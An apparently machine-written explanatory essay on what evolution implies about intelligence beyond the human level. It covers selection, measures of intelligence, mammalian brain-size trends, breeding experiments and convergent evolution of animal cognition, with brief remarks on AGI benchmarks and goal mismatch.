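# What evolutionary history implies about intelligence beyond the human level

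## What can evolutionary history be asked about intelligence?

Human intelligence is a product of biological evolution, and it is the only known case of a natural process producing minds that can do science. People therefore look to evolutionary history for evidence of how far intelligence can go beyond the human level. "Human level" here means performing about as well as capable humans across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans across most of those tasks. The evidence is unusual because it comes from a single history, and because evolution favours reproduction, which a better brain sometimes helps but often does not.

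### Natural selection and its products

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace announced the theory of natural selection in 1858. In the 1970s the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out these conditions and the objections to them. Darwin illustrated the theory with wolves. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, many of them long-legged, until long legs become the norm.

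Even a small advantage can make a variant common if it lasts. Suppose one individual in 10,000 carries a new variant, and carriers leave 1% more descendants per generation than non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years at 25 years per generation, the ratio has grown about 21,000-fold, and roughly two-thirds of the population carry the variant. This assumes the variant is not lost by chance early on, as most new variants are.

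In evolutionary theory, fitness is how many descendants or gene copies a trait's carriers leave, relative to others in the population. Critics have long complained that this makes "survival of the fittest" empty, because it then means only that those who leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Most philosophers of biology answer that fitness is a disposition, so a fit animal can die in a rockfall before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* shows that this disposition is still hard to define, because organisms with the same average number of offspring can leave different numbers of descendants. An organism that has two offspring every year has four descendants after two generations, while one that alternates between one and three has three, though both average two a year. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*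 (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) explains the modern notion of inclusive fitness, which adds to an individual's own reproduction its effects on the reproduction of its kin, weighted by how closely they are related.

Selection has no foresight. It works on whatever variants exist, and it does not guarantee improvement. *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory* points out that the average fitness of a population need not rise even in a stable environment. In a forest, for example, each tree gains by growing taller than its neighbours, but when they all do so, every tree puts much of its resources into its trunk and gets about as much light as before.

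Not every trait of an organism exists because selection favoured it. Buss and colleagues define an adaptation as an inherited and reliably developing trait that came to exist because it helped its carriers, directly or indirectly, to reproduce. A by-product accompanies an adaptation but did not itself help its carriers reproduce. Calcium makes bones strong, for example, but it also makes them white, which has no such benefit. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called by-products of this kind "spandrels", a term from architecture. *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* describes them as forms that arise as a necessary consequence of some other design decision. Gould thought that art, language, commerce and war might all be spandrels of the large human brain. Buss and colleagues reply that each case needs its own evidence, and that complexity, economy and precision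 in a trait are evidence against its being an accident.

The distinction matters for arguments about the limits of intelligence. Our ancestors did not have more children than their rivals because they could prove theorems. If skill at higher mathematics is a by-product of abilities that served other ends, then selection never acted on it directly, and the lack of better mathematicians than the ones we have is poor evidence that better ones would be hard to make.

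### What "intelligence" means for an animal, a person and a machine

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed some seventy published definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, drew on neuroscience work with macaques, ferrets, crows, octopuses, bees and flies. They found no agreed definition and adopted Legg and Hutter's for the sake of coherence. The definition is reasonable, but intelligence defined this way is difficult to measure.

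Animal intelligence is hard to test because an experimenter cannot explain the task. She has to lead the rat to it with food, and when the rat fails, it may not have understood the task, or been unable to make out the shapes, or not been hungry. The choice of sense can also decide the result, since rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than by their other senses. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail drew an extreme conclusion from this problem, claiming that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence at all, in kind or in degree. Few accepted the claim, but it has been hard to refute. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, reviewing some thirty years of research, finds it less implausible than it once seemed, since a real difference in intelligence can be established only after ruling out differences in perception, motor skill and motivation.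 *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* accepts the criticism that no one can assert or deny differences of degree without a definition of intelligence that yields a scale.

The opposite error is to rank species on a single ladder, with worms at the bottom and humans at the top. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon remarked that nobody would rank dolphins, moles, bats and gibbons by how good they are at locomotion. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* answers that one can at least measure speed or endurance, and likewise the ability to solve problems. That is true, but it gives several scales and no rule for combining them. *In what sense are dogs special?* takes what seems the sensible position, that species do differ in cognition and that the differences make sense only in light of each species' ancestry and way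 of life.

Intelligence is measured much better in people, but the scores have a narrower meaning. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet gave children thirty short tasks and compared each child with others of the same age. Modern IQ tests still compare people with one another, and their scores are adjusted to an average of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. Most rest on a model that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) summarises as a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the base, broad ones such as memory and reasoning above them, and a general factor, *g*, at the top. This factor reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of task to do well on others. The scores are stable and predict school results. But an IQ of 130 is a rank within a particular human population, somewhere in the top 2 or 3%, rather than an amount of anything, and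 it has no obvious meaning for a crow or a computer program.

Machines break the tests in a different way. A person who plays excellent chess must have learned it, so the chess is a sign of a general capacity to learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for software, because with enough built-in knowledge or training data its makers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a given task. He would measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it started with. Legg and Hutter tried instead to do without the human yardstick. Their measure for an agent π is

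Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments weigh more. In principle an ant, a person and a chatbot would each get a number. In practice nobody can work the number out, because no general method exists for computing K, and the weights shift with the programming language one picks.

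So most evaluators of AI compare machines with people, and the result depends on which people they choose. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. It also proposes a profile across ten mental faculties instead of a single score, since a system can beat nearly everyone at one faculty and fall below the median at another. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the whole world population. It defines the difficulty of a task as −log(p), where p is the share of humanity that would succeed at it. If the logarithm has base 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2. With about eight billion people alive, a task that only one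 of them could do is just short of level 10, and a task that nobody could do has no finite level. Tests normed on humans can therefore show that a machine has left the human range, but they can't measure how far beyond it the machine is.

### Three stand-ins, and what they miss

Since nobody can test extinct species, and testing living ones is so fraught, researchers often measure brains instead.

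The simplest measure is absolute brain size, meaning mass or volume. A human brain weighs about 1.35 kilograms and a sperm whale's around 8. Large bodies have more muscle to control and more skin to monitor, so some of the whale's extra brain tissue may have little to do with solving problems. Brain size also doesn't reflect how tightly the tissue is packed or how it is organised. Crow brains are very small by mammalian standards, yet Gogola and colleagues report that crows have cognitive abilities comparable to those of some primates.

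Relative brain size adjusts for body size, but a plain ratio overcorrects because small animals have proportionally large brains. The brain is about 2% of a human's weight and several times that in some shrews. Biologists therefore compare a species' brain size with that expected for a typical animal of its body size. An increase beyond what body size predicts is called encephalization. The best-known measure, the psychologist Harry Jerison's encephalization quotient, divides brain mass by 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both in grams. Humans score about 7. However, body size can change for reasons unrelated to the brain. A lineage whose bodies shrink while its brains stay the same size will score higher without becoming more intelligent, and some capuchin monkeys score above gorillas.

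Neuron count comes closer to counting the brain's working parts, but it leaves out where the neurons are and how they connect. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Neurons also can't be counted in fossils. A skull preserves only the brain's volume and some of its outer shape, so the evidence about intelligence in extinct hominins (the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees) is largely brain volume, along with stone tools.

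Another problem is that researchers often choose species for testing because their brains are unusually large or small, as *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* notes. Apes, elephants, dolphins, crows and parrots get the attention, while an animal with a medium-sized brain and unsuspected abilities may never be tested.

### A short timeline

The dates below for the Earth, complex cells and animals come from *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025). The other dates are commonly used round figures, and new fossils could change several of them.

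| Event | Approximate time before present |
|---|---|
| The Earth forms | 4.5 billion years |
| Life | at least 3.5 billion years; older traces are in dispute |
| Complex cells (with a nucleus) | fossils from 1.7 billion years |
| Animals diverge from other lineages | 800 million years |
| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 6 to 8 million years |
| Genus *Homo* | 2.8 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years |
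| Farming | 12,000 years |
| Modern science | 400 years |

The table's entries down to *Homo sapiens* record genetic change, but farming and science came too quickly for that. The four hundred years of science span only sixteen human generations, in which a genetic variant with a 1% advantage per generation would become only about 17% more common relative to its rivals. Reading the whole column as a single accelerating curve therefore combines biological evolution with the accumulation of knowledge, and this needs an argument.

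### Evidence that only survivors can collect

All of these dates come from a planet where evolution produced observers. This creates an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be collected only where observers have evolved.

Take two imaginary galaxies, each with a million planets that bear life. In one galaxy, intelligent observers evolve on half the planets. In the other they evolve on exactly one. Now ask the observers in each what happened on their own world. Every one of them, in both galaxies, reports an unbroken chain of ancestors leading from microbes to themselves. "It happened here" is what they would all find, so it cannot tell them whether intelligence is common or a freak. (Some philosophers hold that the bare fact of existing as an observer should favour the crowded galaxy. Others reject this.)

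Evidence can help if it might have differed between inhabited planets. Observers could check whether a trait arose many times on their world, including in lineages that did not lead to them, or whether they themselves appeared early or late in their planet's habitable life. The "hard steps" model that Watson develops uses timing in this way.

### Four separate inferences

A popular argument about machine intelligence combines at least four inferences, each of which can fail while the others hold. The argument is that blind evolution turned apes into engineers within a few million years by tripling the size of their brains, so deliberate engineering should soon produce minds far beyond ours, and these minds will want what we design them to want.

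One question is whether some ceiling prevents minds from being much better than human ones. The answer depends on what limits brains, such as their energy supply, the width of the birth canal and the speed of nerve signals, and on whether those limits would apply to a mind built from something else. Even with an answer, we would not know how long it takes to get near any ceiling.

Another question is how improbable or demanding the route to human-level intelligence was. The evidence is the timeline and the number of times complex intelligence evolved independently, and the selection effect distorts the answer to this question the most. The difficulty of reaching human level doesn't determine how much higher intelligence can go, since human level could be easy to reach and close to the maximum, or require a billion-to-one accident and be far below it.

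The slope, or returns on cognition, is how much ability or fitness increases with a given increase in brain or computing resources. Even within biology, a gain in ability need not bring a similar gain in fitness. A larger brain might have made a hominin a far better planner and still added almost nothing to its number of surviving children, because the brain had to be fed. If brains stopped growing for that reason, the halt reflects the food a larger brain needed and doesn't show whether more brain would have meant more ability. Comparisons between species also depend on the choice of proxy for brain resources, since a slope plotted against brain volume can look quite different when plotted against neuron count.

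The last inference concerns whether the goals of a product of selection match what selection favoured. Selection favoured leaving descendants, and one result in humans is a taste for sugar and fat. This taste presumably guided our ancestors towards useful foods, as Buss and colleagues suggest, but it persists where sweets are cheap and starvation is rare. Less intelligent animals show the same kind of gap. Male jewel beetles in Western Australia try to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown, dimpled glass resembles a female's wing cases.

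## Does natural selection favour greater intelligence?

A jewel beetle that could tell a female from a beer bottle would probably leave more offspring than one that could not. But selection won't necessarily give jewel beetles better brains, because a better brain also has disadvantages. Nerve tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal that is still learning makes mistakes and spends time in the open, where predators can find it.

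Natural selection favours a slightly larger brain only when the extra tissue brings an animal more offspring than the animal forgoes to grow and feed it. If the loss is greater than the gain, selection favours a smaller brain. Both the gain and the loss depend on food, predators and rivals, so a drought or a new competitor can reverse the direction of selection within the same species.

Selection therefore has no target, whether intelligence or anything else. A trend towards intelligence could still exist if an extra gram of brain tissue happened to increase fitness overall in most lineages most of the time.

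### Driven and passive trends

The cleverest animals alive today are far cleverer than anything that lived a billion years ago. Stephen Jay Gould argued in the 1990s that such a rise can happen even if natural selection doesn't favour it. Life began close to the minimum size and complexity, so it could spread only towards larger and more complex forms. He compared this to a drunk staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunk ends up in the gutter because the wall limits how far he can stagger the other way.

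A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the floor and each moves one step up or down with equal probability, except that a lineage at the floor can only go up. After 100 moves, the average lineage is about eight steps above the floor and the highest is more than thirty. Someone who looked only at the average or the highest lineage would see steady progress, even though about seven in ten lineages are still within ten steps of the floor, much as bacteria still outnumber everything else.

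This is a passive trend. In a driven trend, increases outnumber decreases even in lineages far from the floor, usually because selection favours increases. In 1994 the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed ways to tell the two apart. One is to check the minimum, which should rise only in a driven trend. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants and count how often the trait increased and decreased. A third is to look at a group whose founder was well above the floor. If its members spread in both directions, the trend is probably passive.

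None of these tests is conclusive. The minimum can rise because small-brained lineages died out for reasons unrelated to their brains, and ancestors can rarely be measured. A driven trend in brain size might also come from selection for something other than intelligence, such as sharper eyesight.

### Mammalian brains over time

Harry Jerison, who devised the encephalization quotient, argued in the 1970s that brains had grown relative to bodies over the history of reptiles, birds and mammals generally. He based this on casts of the inside of fossil skulls, which he compared with the brains of living species. Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, object that Jerison's data mainly show a widening spread of brain sizes, which drift could also produce. The minimum brain size relative to body size may have risen slightly. *Digitized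 endocasts and brains* finds that a few extinct mammals fall below the range of 647 living species, but a few specimens are weak evidence of selection for larger brains across all mammals.

Shultz and Dunbar tested directly whether later genera of mammals had larger brains than earlier ones of the same body size. They collected brain and body sizes for 511 living and fossil species from six groups of mammals, along with the date at which each genus first appeared. Later genera did have larger brains across the whole sample, but the groups differed widely. The increase was five times as steep in primates as in carnivores. Within the carnivores, dogs and their relatives showed an increase, while cats and their relatives showed none.

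The groups with the steepest slopes were also those in which most living species form stable social groups. Shultz and Dunbar take this as support for the hypothesis that social life drove brain growth. The correlation is high (0.92), but it rests on six data points, and species in the more social groups may share other traits, such as long lives. The fossil data are also patchy. Only four of the insectivores in the sample were fossils, and early apes are scarce.

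For nearly a century, almost all biologists have corrected for body size by assuming that brain size plotted against body size gives a straight line on logarithmic scales, according to *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*. Using a family tree of 1,504 mammal species, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) found in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* that the line bends. Brain size increases more slowly with body size among large mammals than among small ones, so a straight line makes large animals look less encephalized than they are.

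After allowing for the bend, they estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the tree, and added up the change along the path from the common ancestor to each living species. Suppose that one monkey's path contains twice as much change as another's. If the change had no preferred direction, the first monkey would be more likely to have a brain of unusual size, but that brain could as easily be small as large. If species with more change behind them consistently have larger brains, the change has mostly been upwards, and the trend is driven. Venditti and colleagues found this pattern only in primates, carnivores and rodents, and most strongly in primates.

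| Group | Change in relative brain size over time: Shultz and Dunbar (slope) | Venditti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | increase (0.0136) | increase |
| Whales and dolphins | increase (0.0095) | no trend |
| Horses, rhinos and tapirs | increase (0.0086) | no separate test |
| Carnivores | increase (0.0027) | increase |
| Cattle, deer, camels and relatives | no trend | no trend |
| Shrews, moles and relatives | no trend | no trend |
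| Rodents | outside the sample | increase |
| Bats | outside the sample | no trend |

The two studies agree about primates and carnivores but disagree about whales, and both reject a general rule for mammals. The evidence for a trend towards larger brains is good in primates. Venditti and colleagues reconstruct an increase in brain mass on over 80% of primate branches, against under 65% for body mass. This resembles McShea's comparison of ancestors with descendants but is weaker evidence, because they reconstructed the ancestral brains with a model that already included the trend. The agreement between the two studies about primates is more persuasive, because they used quite different methods.

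Brains have also shrunk in some lineages. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) analysed 107 extinct and 1,311 living species and sorted them into 30 grades, each with its own relationship between brain and body size. In six of the groups that branched off from the ancestral mammalian grade, average brain size fell by more than the change in body size would explain. These groups include bats, marsupials, shrews and their relatives, and two large branches of the rodents. A rodent trend towards larger brains is compatible with this if brains shrank when those branches arose and grew later. Bats' brains may have shrunk because extra weight makes flying harder.

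Researchers dispute how many of these grades are real. Venditti and colleagues argue that a single curve fits the mammal data better than separate straight lines, and that many supposed shifts between grades are artefacts of fitting straight lines to a curved relationship. Smaers and colleagues found that many shifts reflect changes in body size. Seals, for example, have small brains for their size largely because selection made their body sizes diverge, perhaps as they adapted to life in water.

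Smaers and colleagues also compare a polar bear with a California sea lion of similar weight. The bear's brain is twice as large, but the sea lion's regions associated with higher cognition are 3.6 times as large as the bear's, relative to regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions. So even the primate result is about brain size, not directly about intelligence. Venditti and colleagues list several possible causes for that result, including social life, diet and the use of forward-facing eyes to control grasping hands, but their data do not show which are responsible.

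### Breeding for brains and for learning

Comparisons between species cannot show what a larger brain does for an animal, because species differ in so many other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by breeding animals for larger brains and seeing what else changes.

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues at Uppsala University did this with guppies, small tropical fish. They had to kill the fish to weigh their brains, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes the procedure. They started with three separate populations of 75 pairs each and scored each pair by how much larger or smaller the parents' brains were than their body length predicted. They then bred the offspring of the top quarter for large brains and the offspring of the bottom quarter for small ones. In later generations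 they bred from the offspring of the 30 highest-scoring pairs in each large-brain line and the 30 lowest-scoring pairs in each small-brain line. Using three lines in each direction guards against mistaking a chance difference in one line for an effect of brain size.

The fish responded quickly. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports that relative brain size differed by 13.6% between the two sets of lines in the fourth generation. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a 15.4% difference by the fifth generation, and an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons.

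Larger brains brought some benefits. Large-brained females did better at a task in which they had to tell two symbols from four to get food. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that larger brains improved survival around predators only in females.

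But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young in their first brood, and the females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. The smaller guts fit a hypothesis that the anthropologist Leslie Aiello helped propose for human evolution, in which a growing brain takes its energy from a shrinking digestive system. Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted to see the same experiment in mice, according to National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*.

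The evidence for a cognitive benefit is weaker than the evidence that brain size grew. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the counting task showed better learning, though Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) reject their challenge in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In a later experiment, reported in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, 96 females from the seventh generation were given a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and brain size made no difference to how they learned. Together, these results suggest that the larger brains helped with some tasks and not with others. Larger brains may also spread without improving cognition. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that genes for larger brains tend to go with more developed sexual traits, so a female preference for showy males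 could enlarge brains as a side effect.

In a study published in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability rather than brain size. They gave the flies orange and pineapple jellies to lay eggs on, one of them laced with bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered both flavours again without the quinine, and bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Because they switched the bitter flavour between generations, an inborn preference for one fruit did not help, and the flies had to remember which flavour had been bitter. They repeated this for 51 generations. From about the fifteenth, the flies clearly avoided the flavour that had been bitter, and tests showed that they learned faster and remembered better. The improvement extended to flavours that the experiment had not used.

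In a follow-up the next year, larvae from the high-learning lines competed less well for scarce food than larvae from unselected lines. *Transgenerational loss and recovery of early learning ability in foraging predatory mites* cites the work as an example of genetic differences in learning and notes that both sets of flies came from the same base population.

Disadvantages of this kind vary a good deal. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long and laid as many eggs as unselected wasps. But when the breeders stopped selecting, later generations returned towards the old learning speed, which suggests that quick learning had a small disadvantage the measurements had missed. The wasps lived in comfortable laboratory conditions, where a disadvantage that depends on hunger would be hard to see.

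These experiments show that selection can improve learning quickly, but a person decided which animals would breed, so they don't show that natural selection favours better learning. In *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015) crossed twelve inbred lines of flies from a natural population and found plenty of heritable variation in learning, so a lack of variation is not the obstacle, at least in the short run. Learning is also useful to flies outside a test tube. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013) released flies in a large greenhouse, where the flies used smells they had learned earlier to find food. If learning is useful and selection could improve it within fifteen generations, the most likely reason wild flies don't learn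 better is that the benefits of better learning don't outweigh its disadvantages.

A rough calculation from the guppy experiment supports the same conclusion. If the large-brained and small-brained lines diverged equally from their starting point, breeding for large brains raised relative brain size by about 1.4% per generation, enough to triple it in fewer than 80 generations. No population could sustain that pace, because variation would run short and the disadvantages of larger brains would grow. But hominin brains took roughly 100,000 generations to triple. Over most of that time, selection for larger brains must have been very weak on balance, or the disadvantages must have cancelled nearly all of the gains.

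### Could intelligence be bad for survival?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence may be a poor strategy for a species. People judge success by technology and control of the environment, which intelligence is good at producing, so Klotz proposes persistence as a more neutral measure. By that measure, the most successful organisms are not intelligent. Horseshoe crabs have lasted some 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria have lasted billions of years.

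This comparison is unfair to humans because *Homo sapiens* is one species, while horseshoe crabs are a group of species, most of them extinct and none close to 450 million years old. Mammals as a group go back around 200 million years, but we can learn very little about general intelligence by comparing them with horseshoe crabs. Countless unintelligent lineages have died out, and Klotz concedes that considering only the surviving ones introduces another bias.

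Our species is so young that its survival so far gives little support to either optimists or pessimists about how long it will last. If species die out at a constant rate, one with an expected lifetime of a million years has a 74% chance of surviving its first 300,000 years, and one with an expected lifetime of ten million has a 97% chance. Surviving that long is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with the longer expected lifetime, which makes it very weak evidence. The observation selection effect weakens it further, because only a species that still exists can observe how long it has lasted.

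Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species, and the survivors tended to be small, able to eat a variety of foods, and able to burrow or live in water. The survival factors Klotz takes from the literature do not include brain size. This omission would be stronger evidence that intelligence didn't help if researchers had tested for an effect of brain size, and in any case nothing alive at the time had general intelligence. Klotz accepts that a more intelligent species might deflect an asteroid, but notes that no species has yet had to.

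Living mammals provide better evidence. Klotz cites a 2016 finding by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies, small litters and late weaning. Klotz compares this with a finding by Daniel Sol and colleagues that larger-brained birds are less likely to die in a given period. The two results concern different animals, and many mammals are endangered today by hunting and habitat loss, which especially harm slow-breeding species. Still, the results illustrate how selection, which has no foresight, can favour a trait in every generation until the species dies out.

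Klotz mainly argues that only intelligence creates threats to its owner's existence, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Cyanobacteria, one of Klotz's own examples of success, are a partial counterexample. They filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them, and many geologists think that the change also helped to freeze the planet. They did this without intelligence, and they survived. Humans are the only species that could destroy itself deliberately, but they have not done so, and so far intelligence has coincided with growth from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion.

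Klotz grants that culture may change this conclusion, since people can pass on knowledge of how to avoid disasters as well as how to cause them. Klotz also thinks an artificial general intelligence would have the same liability even if its makers gave it good aims, but admits that machines reproduce and use energy differently from organisms. The weakest part of the argument is the inference from one young species to all intelligent beings, biological or not. The much more modest claim that intelligence has not been proven advantageous over evolutionary time is correct.

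### What "selection favours intelligence" can mean

The claim that natural selection favours greater intelligence makes sense only for a particular population under particular conditions. It was true of Mery and Kawecki's flies while the survival of their eggs depended on remembering a bitter taste, and it stopped being true of the wasps once the breeders stopped selecting for quick learning. It may have been true of many primate lineages over the past 55 million years, if their brains grew because of selection for intelligence and not for vision or the use of the hands.

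There is no good evidence that evolution as a whole pushes towards intelligence. A passive spread from simple beginnings would produce a few very intelligent species without any such push, and bats and shrews evolved smaller brains for their size and survived. Anyone who argues that intelligence was bound to arise therefore has to explain why the conditions that reward it were bound to occur and to last long enough for it to evolve.

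## How many times has complex intelligence evolved?

If the conditions that favor intelligence were common, it should have evolved many times in separate lineages. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergent evolution. Flight, for example, evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. The number of times intelligence has evolved depends on the standard used. Several groups of animals seem to have complex cognition, meaning that they can plan, draw inferences or keep track of what others know. Only humans have technological intelligence, the kind needed to build a radio telescope.

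### What a count of origins shows

Suppose that 1,000 lineages besides our own each had the same chance of evolving some trait. The probability that exactly three of them would evolve it is about 6% if that chance was one in a thousand, but less than one in a billion if it was one in a million. Three independent origins would be overwhelming evidence that evolution can reach the trait fairly easily.

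A single origin is much harder to interpret. If each lineage had a one in a thousand chance of evolving the trait, all 1,000 other lineages would fail 37% of the time. If the chance was one in a billion, they would almost always fail. Their failure therefore favours the smaller chance by a factor of less than three, although the two chances differ a million-fold. It does rule out an easy trait, because at one in a hundred the others would all fail only about once in 23,000 tries. If observers need the trait, our own success adds no evidence, because observers will always find that their own lineage succeeded, however small the chance was (the observation selection effect). The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from following, for example by taking their food and land.

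This arithmetic treats the lineages as independent, but all of them inherited much from common ancestors. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, makes this objection to the standard example of convergence, the eye. The animals that evolved eyes separately shared ancestors for about 3,500 million years and split roughly 500 million years ago, so they have been independent for only about 12% of their history. That percentage doesn't mean much, since their ancestors were single cells for most of the shared period, but those ancestors did pass on light-sensitive proteins and the genes that control development. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on a mouse gene, Pax6, in the developing legs and wings of fruit flies, and extra eyes grew there. These were fly eyes, which suggests that flies and mice inherited the gene's role in making eyes from a common ancestor.

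If three of a thousand related lineages evolve a trait, we learn how likely the trait was given what their common ancestor already had, but not how likely that ancestor was to evolve.

### Clever birds, cephalopods, whales, elephants and apes

The dates for cephalopods and toothed whales below are Lineweaver's, and the others are commonly used round figures.

| Group | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor probably had |
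|---|---|---|
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 600 million years ago | neurons, and at most a very simple brain |
| Crows and parrots | 320 million years ago | a small vertebrate brain |
| Elephants | 100 million years ago | a small mammalian brain |
| Toothed whales | 85 million years ago | a small mammalian brain |
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | 6 to 8 million years ago | a large ape brain |

Corvids, the family of crows and jays, are the best-studied clever birds. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues at Cambridge tested whether western scrub jays could plan for breakfast. Each jay alternated mornings between two rooms and got breakfast in only one of them. One evening the experimenters gave the jays pine nuts and somewhere to hide them in both rooms, and the jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. The jays might simply have hidden food where they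 remembered being hungry, so in a second experiment they got breakfast in both rooms, but a different food in each. They tended to store each food in the room where they hadn't been given it.

Parrots can reason about proportions. In 2020 Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor taught six keas, large parrots from New Zealand, that they could swap a black token for food but not an orange one. An experimenter then drew one token from each of two jars, hid each token in a separate fist, and let the bird choose a fist. In one test both jars held 20 black tokens, but one held 100 orange tokens and the other only 4. The keas preferred the fist that had drawn from the jar with 4 orange tokens, so they were not choosing by the number of black tokens alone. Parrots are close relatives of songbirds, the group that includes crows, so it is unclear whether to count the intelligence of parrots and crows as one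 origin or two.

Cephalopods are the most distant case. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) gave six cuttlefish a choice between eating a piece of prawn immediately and waiting for a door to open so they could eat a live shrimp, which they preferred. Each cuttlefish's longest wait was between 50 and 130 seconds. When the shrimp was behind a door that never opened, they ate the prawn without waiting, which suggests that they had waited earlier to get the shrimp.

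In two similar experiments on cooperation, elephants and dolphins waited for their partners. In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues in Thailand gave pairs of Asian elephants a table of food that they could pull in only by hauling on both ends of a rope together. If one elephant pulled alone, the rope slipped out. Elephants that arrived first learned to wait up to 45 seconds for their partner, and they mostly didn't pull when the partner couldn't reach its end. One young female found that she could stand on her end and let her partner do the pulling. In 2018 Kelly Jaakkola and colleagues in Florida had pairs of bottlenose dolphins swim across a lagoon and press two underwater buttons within a second of each other. A dolphin sent ahead by as much as 20 seconds usually waited for the other. In *Beautiful Minds—For How Long*, a review of a book comparing primates with whales and dolphins, Marino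 (2008) sees the two groups as a compelling case of convergence. She thinks the demands of social life mattered more than the physical differences between land and sea.

Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) showed great apes films in which a man watched a person in an ape suit hide in one of two haystacks. The person in the suit then left while the man was away. When the man came back to search, most of the apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the person in the suit to be. However, great apes don't add a separate origin to the count, because humans are great apes, and we and chimpanzees probably inherited much of our intelligence from the same ancestor.

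Most of these experiments used only a handful of animals, and researchers dispute what they show. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that flexible behaviour is weak evidence on its own but much stronger when the animal also lives in a varied environment and has suitable brain structures. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) accept that distantly related species may behave intelligently in similar ways but deny that they must therefore think in similar ways. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm goes on exploring. Cephalopods also mostly live short, solitary lives, unlike the large-brained vertebrates, and their brain size doesn't correlate with how social they are.

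They are probably right that no single thing called intelligence evolved in all these animals. But if very different nervous systems can solve similar problems, intelligence can evolve in more ways. The astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar argument in a 1995 debate about the search for extraterrestrial life, which Lineweaver quotes. Sagan thought each path to intelligence might be unlikely, but there could be many of them.

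### How birds and mammals build their forebrains

In the first half of the twentieth century, anatomists thought that birds acted largely by reflex, because they have no neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the mammalian brain. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes the research that overturned this view. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird forebrain, the dorsal ventricular ridge, has circuits much like those of the neocortex, and he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have. He concluded that the two structures had evolved separately.

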